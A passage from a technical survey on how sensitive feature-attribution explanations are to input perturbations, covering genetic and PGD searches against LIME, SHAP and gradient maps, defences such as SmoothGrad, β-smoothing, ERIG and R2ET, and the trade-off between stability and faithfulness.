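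The drawback is the running time. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 explanations on an A100 graphics processor. Multiplying by 500 iterations gives the time per image for a full search:

| Dataset | Gradient × input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 seconds | 3.6 hours | 14 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 45 seconds | 36 hours | 41 hours |
| CelebA | 31 seconds | 4.0 days | 4.3 days |

### What the genetic search found

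Huang and colleagues measure damage by the correlation between the original and the perturbed map, and call the two maps inconsistent if it is below 0.4. For LIME and SHAP with about 40 superpixels, the search lowered the correlation to 0.002 or less on all three datasets. Increasing the number of masks from 50 to 500 made no clear difference.

The tiny differences between these values have no meaning, because a score of 0.0001 is no worse for a user than one of 0.001. The search maximises the inverse of the correlation's absolute value, so it favours maps that are uncorrelated with the original. By this measure, a map with a correlation of −0.8 would even count as less damaged than one with a correlation of 0.1.

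A second experiment is more informative. Huang and colleagues repeated the test for LIME with 200 masks but kept the superpixels of the original image. They also estimated what share of the ball gives inconsistent maps, using subset simulation, a method that breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones:

| Dataset | Superpixels | Lowest correlation found | Typical share of inconsistent maps |
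|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | recomputed | 0.00007 | 69% |
| MNIST | fixed | 0.36 | about $10^{-15}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | recomputed | 0.0001 | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed | 0.0004 | at most about $10^{-43}$ |
| CelebA | recomputed | 0.00001 | 1.7% |
| CelebA | fixed | 0.35 | at most about $10^{-43}$ |

On MNIST and CelebA, most of the apparent sensitivity came from recomputing the superpixels for each image. Random masks can't have been the main cause, because fixing the superpixels would not have removed the noise from the masks. On CIFAR-10, fixing the superpixels made inconsistent maps far too rare for any random test to find, but the genetic search still found them. Users whose software recomputes the superpixels for every image will still see the higher sensitivity, but fixing them gives a fairer test of whether the model's response to missing regions is stable.

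This choice also reverses the comparison with gradient-based explainers. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same type, the typical share of inconsistent maps was about $10^{-9}$ for gradient times input and $10^{-20}$ for Integrated Gradients. LIME does much worse than either method when superpixels are recomputed, but better than either when they are fixed. All of them fail when judged by the lowest correlation, because the search found a correlation below 0.04 in every case.

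For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report results for only one perturbation-based explainer, Extremal Perturbations, on 20 images. This explainer looks for the image region that most increases a given output. Their search reduced its correlation to 0.13, the lowest of five explainers, compared with 0.16 for gradient times input and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients.

### Searches on text

Text has no natural norm ball, so the tests limit the number of replaced words and require the new text to mean roughly the same. Burger and Walter attacked LIME explanations of two classifiers, one for short tweets and one that assigns diagnoses to symptom descriptions. The predicted class had to stay the same. They compared a greedy search, which goes through the words one at a time, with a small genetic search that used a population of 10 for 10 generations.

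The genetic search often did better than the greedy search. For the symptom texts, it reduced one rank-based similarity to 30 per cent in 45 per cent of cases, against 9 per cent for the greedy search. By another measure, the genetic search reached the same threshold by replacing three words, while the greedy search had to replace at least seven. But the genetic search did worse in some settings and took about 250 per cent more time.

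The choice of similarity measure mattered even more than the search. At the 30 per cent threshold on the symptom texts, the genetic search succeeded in every case under a measure that counts swapped pairs of words, but in only 5 per cent of cases under one that counts shared words.

In one example, replacing "really" with "truly" in a patient's complaint cut the similarity of the explanations to 49 per cent. In another, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips" in the description of a rash. That changes the location of a symptom, so a different explanation might be justified. Interpreting a high sensitivity score on text therefore requires checking which words changed.

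### Recent tests and the shortage of worst-case searches

Worst-case searches against perturbation-based explainers are still rare. The 2026 searches by Mehrpanah and colleagues and by Myana and colleagues, described earlier, concentrate on gradient-based explainers and attention maps. Other recent work covers perturbation-based explainers but uses milder tests.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces Reveal-IG, a relative of Integrated Gradients, and compares its stability with that of several other explainers on three tabular datasets. The paper measures stability as the largest change in the explanation over 50 random directions, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 in standardised features. Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every dataset and was substantially more stable than the perturbation-based baselines. This agrees with the conclusion of Alvarez-Melis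 and Jaakkola.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) tested TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, on models that detect attacks in network traffic. The perturbations had to preserve the predicted class and could change the model's confidence by at most 0.05. Explanations of the random forest were the most stable overall. With XGBoost, the ranking of the features mostly survived, but the top features and the size of the scores changed more. TreeSHAP does not rely on random masks, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

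Tolay's timings suggest that a proper search would be feasible for some of these models. Explaining 5,000 records took 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. A SAFARI search uses 500,000 evaluations per record, which at the same rates would take about 19 hours for the forest and two and a half minutes for XGBoost.

The best-known attack on LIME and SHAP changes the model rather than the input. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create when they mask features, so the explanations hide the discrimination. Lin and colleagues show that conditional removal protects against such changes to the model, because it runs the model only on realistic inputs. Its guarantee against changes to the input is weaker, however, at $L + 2BM$ instead of $L$,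 so an explainer that resists one kind of manipulation may be more exposed to the other.

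## Ways to lower worst-case sensitivity

One way to lower sensitivity is to compute the attribution differently, for example by averaging it over nearby inputs. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged and works for a model already in use. Another way is to retrain the model so that its gradient changes more slowly, which may reduce accuracy but can lower the sensitivity of several explainers at once.

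Either kind of defence needs to be tested with an attack designed against it. An attack on an image's plain gradient map does not target the smoothed map, so the smoothed map may change little under that attack and still be easy to distort with another. Random noise is an even weaker test. The search has to maximise the sensitivity of the defended explainer itself, which for smoothing means differentiating through the smoothing step.

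### Averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and the same recipe works for any explainer. Yeh and colleagues write the smoothed attribution as

$$\Phi_k(x) = \int \Phi(z)\, k(x, z)\, dz,$$

where the kernel $k(x, z)$ is the weight of the nearby input $z$ and the weights sum to 1. Their Theorem 4.1 limits the max-sensitivity of the smoothed map:

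$$S_{\max}(\Phi_k; x, r) \;\le\; \int S_{\max}(\Phi; z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz.$$

The reason is simple if the weights depend only on $z - x$, as they do for Gaussian noise. Moving the input by $\delta$ then moves every point in the average by $\delta$ too. The average therefore changes by the average of the changes at the individual points, and the change at each point $z$ can't exceed the max-sensitivity at $z$.

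Smoothing lowers the peaks of sensitivity but adds some sensitivity at inputs that had none. The earlier single unit, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, shows both effects with a radius of 0.2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $x = 9.9$, the plain gradient can jump from 0 to 1. The smoothed gradient is the probability that a noisy copy of the input lies above 10. It rises from 0.42 at 9.9 to 0.58 at 10.1, a change of 0.16, which is below the theorem's bound of about 0.3. At $x = 9.5$, the kink is outside the radius, so the plain gradient's max-sensitivity is 0, but the smoothed gradient can still change by 0.12.

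### When smoothing also lowers infidelity

An explainer that returns the same map for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero and is useless. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure a second quantity, infidelity, alongside sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random and usually large change to the input, such as the removal of a square patch. The product $I \cdot \Phi(x)$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the other bracket is the actual change. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with $I = 1$, the gradient predicts a change of 2, the actual change is 1, and the squared gap is 1.

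Smoothing might be expected to raise infidelity, since it mixes in attributions that belong to other inputs. Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which it does the opposite:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model responds to $I$ similarly at $x$ and at its neighbours, but the neighbours' attributions predict that response poorly. $C_2$ is the square of the average error in these predictions, divided by the average squared error. It never exceeds 1, and it is small when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Smoothing therefore helps when the attribution is noisier than the model. Specifically, it brings infidelity below the neighbourhood average if $C_2 < 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. For example, if $C_1 = 0.04$, $C_2$ must be below 0.6.

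The paper's condition, $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, is too weak because the denominator is positive only for $C_1 < 1/4$. The triangle inequality gives a slightly better denominator, $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which works for any $C_1$ below 1.

The measurements mostly agree with the theory:

| Explainer | Dataset | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
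| Gradient × input | MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient × input | CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient × input | ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | MNIST | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing did not lower the sensitivity of gradient times input and barely lowered that of guided backpropagation (from 1.18 to 1.15), although Yeh and colleagues summarise the results as an improvement in both measures for every explainer and dataset. Since the scores come from random points in the ball, they show only that smoothed maps are steadier under noise, not that they would resist a search for the worst-case perturbation.

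More recently, Myana and colleagues combined Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, using 10 noisy copies with 20 path points each, for the same total of 200 passes as ordinary Integrated Gradients. Sensitivity fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5 on all six networks, but they too measured it only under random noise.

### Rounding off the network's kinks

Another option is to smooth the network instead of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper bound on the change in a softplus network's normalised gradient map. The bound is proportional to $\beta$, which controls how sharply the softplus function bends. They therefore propose β-smoothing, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the explanation on a softplus copy with a small $\beta$. A value of around 1 worked well in their experiments.

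Here the user sees the softplus copy's own map, whereas an attacker uses such a copy only to guide the search. For the single ReLU unit at 9.9 with a radius of 0.2, the gradient changes by 1 in the original, by 0.46 in the copy with $\beta = 10$, and by 0.05 in the copy with $\beta = 1$.

For a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, β-smoothing is a form of SmoothGrad. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient under bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of about $1.8 / (\beta \|w\|)$, so a smaller $\beta$ corresponds to more noise. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where they only observed that the two methods give similar-looking maps. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

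Dombrowski and colleagues first manipulated images to distort the unsmoothed map, then found that gradually lowering $\beta$ restored the original map, as did raising SmoothGrad's noise level. This shows that smoothing can undo the work of an attacker who did not expect it, but not that it can resist an attacker who did. They therefore also attacked the smoothed explainers directly. Both resisted substantially better than their unsmoothed versions, and about equally well. Because that attack has no fixed radius, the results demonstrate resistance but do not give a max-sensitivity for either method.

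The drawback of β-smoothing is that the map describes the copy, and a copy with a small $\beta$ can be a very different function from the original network. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of trained networks with softplus units and also used the copies for predictions. The accuracy of a ResNet50 on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance level, and that of a vision transformer fell from 67 to 59 per cent. A user of β-smoothing would not see this loss, because the original network still makes the predictions, so it would be sensible to check the copy's accuracy before trusting its maps.

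### Limiting how far gradients can shift the weights

ERIG (Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients), the method of Myana and colleagues, changes what happens along the path of Integrated Gradients. Let $\Delta f_k$ be the change in output at step $k$ of the path from the baseline to the input, and let $g_i$ be the derivative for feature $i$ at that point. ERIG divides each output change among the features with softmax weights:

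$$\Phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)} \, \Delta f_k, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2 / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2 / \tau)}.$$

These weights are the most even (highest-entropy) ones that sum to 1 and give sensitive features at least a certain emphasis. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even they are.

Suppose a perturbation changes the gradient at some step from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Under IDGI, whose weights are proportional to $g_i^2$, the first feature's share of that step falls from 80 to 20 per cent. Under ERIG with $\tau = 3$ it falls from 73 to 27 per cent, and with $\tau = 100$ it falls from 50.7 to 49.3 per cent.

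For a model with Lipschitz constant $L_f$, whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, and a path of length $\ell$, Myana and colleagues bound the change in the attribution by

$$\|\Delta\Phi\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2} L_g \ell\Big) \|\delta\|_2 \;+\; \frac{L_f^2 L_g \ell}{2\tau}\, \|\delta\|_2 \;+\; O(\|\delta\|_2^2).$$

The first term covers the change in the model's output along the path and does not depend on $\tau$. The term with $1/(2\tau)$ covers the shift in the weights, so doubling the temperature halves that term. The constants are unknown for real networks, so the best $\tau$ cannot be calculated from the formula. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3. Below that, the maps were much less stable. At high temperatures the weights become nearly equal, and the maps were worse at picking out the object and the pixels that affect the prediction.

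ERIG still had the lowest scores on all six networks under the right kind of test, a PGD search aimed at ERIG itself, with derivatives that pass through the softmax. It takes about 25 per cent longer per path point than Integrated Gradients.

However, as $\tau$ grows, every pixel's weight approaches $1/d$, and the map approaches a flat one, which can hardly change because it contains no information. Flattening also shrinks the first term in practice, since the weight vector's length falls from as much as 1 to $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Dividing by the size of the map does not fix this. If the scores change from (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00, 1.01), the relative change is only 1.6 per cent, but the order reverses, and a heat map with rescaled colours would reverse too. The cosine objective of the PGD search would also barely change.

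Myana and colleagues report that at $\tau = 3$ the weights are close to uniform only where the output is flat, and that they concentrate about as much as IDGI's where the output changes quickly. This suggests that ERIG's maps are not simply flat. Measuring top-$k$ overlap under an attack on the ranking would test this more directly.

Two of their variants show that the stability is easily lost. Multiplying each weight by the sign of its derivative improved the overlap between the map and the object on every network, for instance from 0.16 to 0.25 on ResNet101. But the sign jumps when a derivative crosses zero, and max-sensitivity under random noise rose almost fiftyfold on ResNet101. Adding SmoothGrad to ERIG, again with only 20 path points per noisy copy, raised max-sensitivity under random noise on four of the six networks.

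### Training against changes in the ranking

Unlike the methods above, training methods reduce the model's curvature, by adding a penalty on it to the classification loss. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that low curvature alone is the wrong goal if users look only at the top features. A curvature penalty doesn't account for the gaps between feature scores, which affect how easily the ranking changes. Two features with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 swap places if the gap between them changes by more than 0.01, while features with scores of 0.80 and 0.20 swap only if it changes by more than 0.60.

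Their method, R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), starts from the ranking thickness introduced earlier, which is the average gap between two scores along the way to a perturbed input. If $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that belongs to feature $i$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap by about $\delta \cdot (H_i - H_j)$. Within a radius $r$, the thickness is therefore, to first order, at least

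$$\Phi_i(x) - \Phi_j(x) - \frac{r}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|_2.$$

Training can raise this value by widening the gap or by reducing the curvature. R2ET does both, minimising

$$L - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} \big(\Phi_i(x) - \Phi_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and the features are in order of their original scores. Estimating the thickness directly would require many perturbed inputs and many points on the way to each of them, with two backward passes per point. With 10 of each, that is 200 backward passes per training image, whereas the lower bound needs 2. A cheaper variant compares only the features just above and just below the top-$k$ cut-off.

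Chen and colleagues compared R2ET with other training methods under two PGD-style attacks. Both attacks target the plain gradient of the trained model and must keep the label unchanged. One, the ranking attack, shrinks the gaps between the top features and the rest, and the other maximises the ℓ2 distance between maps. The table gives the percentage of top features that remained in the top group after the ranking attack. It uses the top 8 features for the tabular datasets, Adult and Bank, and the top 50 for the two image datasets and the graph dataset, ADHD.

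| Training | Addition or change | Adult | Bank | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 87.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | squared size of the weights | 91.7 | 82.4 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | rounded kinks | 97.4 | 95.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty | estimated Hessian norm | 87.1 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial training | loss at a perturbed input | 68.4 | 80.0 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
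| R2ET, gaps only | score gaps | 97.5 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET | score gaps and Hessian norm | 92.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

On the image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It estimates the Hessian norm with little computation by comparing the gradient at the input with the gradient a small step away. On the tabular datasets, the improvement comes from the gap term, and adding the Hessian term makes the results worse. On Bank, full R2ET does worse than standard training. Weight decay, which is supposed to limit curvature by keeping the weights small, makes little difference except on Adult. Penalising the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the approach of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, took too much computation for all but the tabular data, where it gave 91.2 on Adult and 76.3 on Bank.

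Chen and colleagues got poor results for adversarial training, but they did not test its strongest form. To save time, they used only a single step to search for the perturbation that most damages the ranking. They then trained the model to classify the perturbed input correctly, using a loss that does not penalise changes in the ranking.

These gains came without an obvious loss of accuracy, because Chen and colleagues kept the models at similar levels of predictive performance. The Hessian penalty was one exception. On a second graph dataset, it had the best overlap, but its AUC (a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes) was 4.6 per cent lower than that of a variant of R2ET.

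Whether a defence appears to work depends on the attack used to test it. On Adult, adversarial training kept 91.4 per cent of the top features under the distance attack, compared with 87.7 per cent for standard training, but under the ranking attack it kept 68.4 per cent, far fewer than standard training. On ADHD, the undefended model kept 81.1 per cent under the distance attack and 45.5 per cent under the ranking attack.

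### Adversarial training and curvature penalties at larger image sizes

Ordinary adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues introduced it, minimises the highest classification loss in the ball. This makes the model's output steadier but doesn't guarantee a steady gradient. For example, the function $f(x) = 0.01 \sin(100x)$ never changes by more than 0.02, yet its gradient swings between −1 and 1. Experiments on whether adversarial training helps explanations have had mixed results. Yeh and colleagues report that it lowered the sensitivity and infidelity of gradient maps. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

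Mehrpanah and colleagues compared it with several alternatives in 2026. One is a gradient penalty, which adds $\lambda \|\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, so it is adversarial training with perturbed weights instead of perturbed inputs. Their own proposal, implicit curvature regularisation, adds nothing to the loss and simply uses a high learning rate. These are the results for ResNet50 on Imagenette, with the plain gradient as the explainer and both maps scaled to unit length:

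| Training | Accuracy | Score, search | Score, random noise | Cost of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | same |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 | same |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | about 4 times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 2 forward, 2 backward passes |
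| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 forward, 2 backward passes |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 | same as standard |

The search attacked each trained network separately, so the comparison is fair in that respect. SAM and the high learning rate both score 0.15 under random noise, but under the search SAM's score is three times the high learning rate's, a difference that a random test would have hidden.

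However, four of the networks have a lower score under the search than under random noise, so the short search probably missed larger changes here too. If both tests used the same ball, the worst case for the high learning rate is at least the 0.15 measured under random noise, not the 0.10 found by the search. The search failed most clearly on the network with softplus units added after training, where it found no instability even though random noise moves the map by 0.13. A longer search with restarts might show that the gains are considerably smaller than reported.

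The gains also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, the searched score rose from 0.35 to 0.57 with the gradient penalty and to 0.45 with SAM. It fell to 0.24 with the high learning rate, 0.18 with adversarial training and 0.08 with softplus units from the start. A gain for the plain gradient doesn't always carry over to other explainers. On the same network, the high learning rate raised the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14 and that of DeepLIFT from 0.06 to 0.13.

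### Why a high learning rate might help

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$ with a single weight $w$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$, which shrinks it only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$. For large networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the version used in practice, theory gives a similar limit of $2/\eta$ on the total curvature with respect to the weights. Because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, an output that is highly sensitive to the input must also be highly sensitive to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine these results to derive a limit on the curvature with respect to the input. This limit falls as $\eta$ rises, assuming that a certain ratio between the size and the sensitivity of the hidden activations does not fall.

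They conclude that the curvature itself falls, at least on average, but their inequalities show only that its upper bound falls. If the bound drops from 10 to 5, the actual curvature could still rise from 1 to 5. For a ReLU network, the argument also leaves out the jumps between linear regions. The case for high learning rates therefore rests mainly on the measurements.

The method adds no computation per step, but it requires finding a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. Vision transformers diverge early, so Mehrpanah and colleagues give the final classification layer a learning rate one-tenth that of the rest of the network. With this change, accuracy on Imagenette rose from 67 to 73 per cent, and the searched score of the plain gradient fell from 0.11 to 0.07. All these networks started from random weights, so the results do not show whether the method would work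 for fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

### Attention maps need a different remedy

The training that steadied the transformer's gradient maps made its attention maps less stable. A high learning rate leads to larger weights in the attention layers. These let the softmax concentrate almost all attention on a few patches, so a layer can reach lower entropy.

Raising the temperature of that softmax would keep the entropy high, but only by making every attention map more uniform. Adversarial training seems to have a similar side effect, since it brought the average entropy close to its maximum. The maps then become more stable but less informative to a user, as with ERIG at a high temperature.

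Mehrpanah and colleagues instead remove the normalisation, so the attention weights no longer have to sum to 1. They replace the softmax with a product of transformed queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that a transformer compares to compute attention. In searches aimed at the attention maps, a high learning rate lowered the maps' sensitivity and concentrated them on parts of the image. This worked only when the transformation was GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and not with similar functions such as the softplus. They do not explain why. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the new attention layers also generalised less well, and the improvement on the training images did not reliably carry over to test images. The new layers also cannot reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

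## What a sensitivity score says about an explanation

An explainer that ignores its input and always returns the same attribution has a max-sensitivity of zero at every radius, for every model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure. The usual response is to report sensitivity alongside faithfulness, which is how well the attribution matches what the model does.

Stability and faithfulness can conflict. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, choose attributions that minimise a weighted sum of both faults: the distance from the model's gradient, and the distance between the explanations of similar inputs. Take two neighbouring inputs with a single feature, where the gradient is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their attributions, the sum is

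$$e_1^2 + (e_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(e_1 - e_2)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the best attributions are the gradients themselves, 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 1/3 and 2/3. As $\lambda$ grows, both approach 1/2, which is perfectly stable but wrong at both inputs. Stability and accuracy conflict unless the two gradients are equal.

### Stability and faithfulness in ERIG

ERIG's temperature $\tau$, which controls how evenly its weights are spread, plays a similar role to $\lambda$. Myana and colleagues chose $\tau = 3$ from a sweep in which fidelity peaked near that value. Above it, instability dropped sharply and then levelled off, while the estimated noise in the maps kept falling up to the highest temperature, 1,000. Tuning $\tau$ for low noise alone would therefore lead to the flattest maps, and tuning it for stability alone would give little reason to prefer 3 to 1,000.

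The fidelity tests in this sweep use only the order of the pixels. An insertion test, for example, reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. Such a test can overrate a flat map. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the attributions (3, 2, 1) and (2.02, 2.00, 1.98) get the same result because they rank the features identically. But if the test removes one feature at random, infidelity is 0 for the first attribution and 0.64 for the second.

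Stability and fidelity are loosely connected in the ResNet101 results. Max-sensitivity is computed from 50 random samples. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower value is better.

| Explainer | Max-sensitivity | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.514 |
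| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.492 | 0.321 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.000086 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| ERIG, $\tau$ falling along the path | 0.0621 | 0.535 | 0.673 |

SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as Integrated Gradients but does worse on both fidelity tests. It is also more stable but less faithful on the other five ImageNet networks in the study and on all five networks trained to recognise pet breeds, and a third fidelity test gives the same result. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can lower infidelity, but they compared each explainer with its own smoothed version, whereas SmoothGrad here averages the plain gradient, so the two results don't conflict. ERIG's sensitivity is more than 100 times lower than IDGI's, and their fidelity is almost the same. Letting the temperature fall along the path raises ERIG's sensitivity about 700-fold, improves insertion and doubles the deletion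 score.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that a robust interpretation should help uncover a faithful one. That may hold for some explainers, and Subhash and colleagues also point out that robustness and faithfulness need not conflict, since adversarial retraining can improve both. But it doesn't hold in general, because the constant picture is robust without being faithful, so faithfulness has to be measured separately.

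A simple check for empty explanations is to change the model and see whether the map changes too. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after, which would be 1 if the map did not change. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions. It rose to between 0.57 and 0.62 when they first took absolute values, which many heat maps show.

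### Whether the explainer or the network is fragile

A large change in the attribution can come from the network rather than from an error in the explainer. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map measures how the model responds to tiny changes at one input. After a perturbation, it measures the response at a different input, so both maps can be correct even if they differ greatly.

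The function with diagonal strips from the section on definitions is an example of this. At (20, 11.9), a tiny increase in the second feature has no effect on the output, while at (20, 12.1) it raises the output by as much as the feature increased. The gradients at these points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), describe this accurately.

The gradients are much less accurate for larger changes. If the second feature rises by 4, the output goes from 16 to 18 at the first point and from 16.1 to 18.1 at the second. The first gradient predicts no change and the second predicts an increase of 4, so each is wrong by 2. The attribution (0.5, 0.5), which SmoothGrad approaches when it averages over a very wide area, predicts the correct increase of 2 at both points. The difference between the gradients therefore accurately reflects the network's fragility for someone interested in steps of 0.01, but it is a fault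 of the explainer for someone interested in steps of 4, because the network responds to those steps in the same way at both points.

The same reasoning applies to any larger change to the input, such as removing a patch. If moving from $x$ to $x'$ alters the attribution's prediction of that change's effect by $a$, but alters the actual effect by only $b$, then by the triangle inequality the prediction is wrong by at least $(a - b)/2$ at one of the two inputs. In the example, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 0, which gives the error of 2. Yeh and colleagues prove a related result: if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. High sensitivity can therefore be evidence against an explainer, but only if someone has also measured how the model responds.

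*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) contains a test that could be adapted to check whether a change in the explanation reflects a change in the model's behaviour. It compares models that perform about equally well on the same task. If their explanations have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The same test could compare an original input with the perturbed one that PGD found. Suppose the top feature in the explanation of a loan decision changes from debt to income. If the model responds more to debt at the first input and more to income at the second, its behaviour has changed. If it responds identically at both, only the explanation has changed. LIME's bins can produce the second result even for a linear model.

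### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to keep the network's fragility from affecting the score by redefining which inputs count as similar. They show that small perturbations can change the prediction as well as the explanation. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent.

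Their measure, output-similarity-based robustness (OSR), compares attributions only within the set

$$N(x) = \big\{x' : |z_y(x') - z_y(x)| \le \kappa, \;\; \|x' - x\|_2 \le \rho \big\},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. The score is the average change in the attribution,

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2,$$

so a lower value means a more robust explainer. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) also restricts the neighbours to inputs with the same model output, but keeps the maximum.

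To find suitable inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. They train a separate GAN for each input they test, using about 1,500 copies of that input as the "real" images. Further loss terms control the class and the logit of the generated images. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a 224 × 224 chest X-ray.

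The logit term does not match the definition. As printed, it equals $\kappa$ minus the drop in the logit while that drop is below $\kappa$, and zero once the drop reaches $\kappa$. An exact copy of the input therefore incurs a penalty of $\kappa$, and the generator can avoid the penalty by lowering the logit by $\kappa$ or more. Only the other loss terms limit the drop. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images still stay within the limit, but the limit is loose. In the examples they show, $\kappa$ is 5, a value they deliberately set high to cover as many similar images as possible. With two classes, if the predicted class's logit is 6 higher than the other's, lowering it by 5 reduces that class's probability from 99.8 to 73 per cent.

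They tested eight explainers on three datasets, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. The badly trained networks had seen the training data only once or twice. A conventional sensitivity measure ranked the explainers differently on the two networks:

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Example of a change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% | SmoothGrad, second to first |
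| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients, last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation, third to last |

OSR ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks for every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the explainer independently of how well the network is trained. However, the definition does not normalise the attributions, so an explainer that returns small numbers will tend to get a low OSR on any network, and that alone could keep the order constant. It is also unclear why the order should be constant, since two networks can curve differently and so affect each explainer differently. Kiourti and colleagues' fidelity results agree with those of Myana and colleagues. SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity, although it was the second most robust explainer by OSR.

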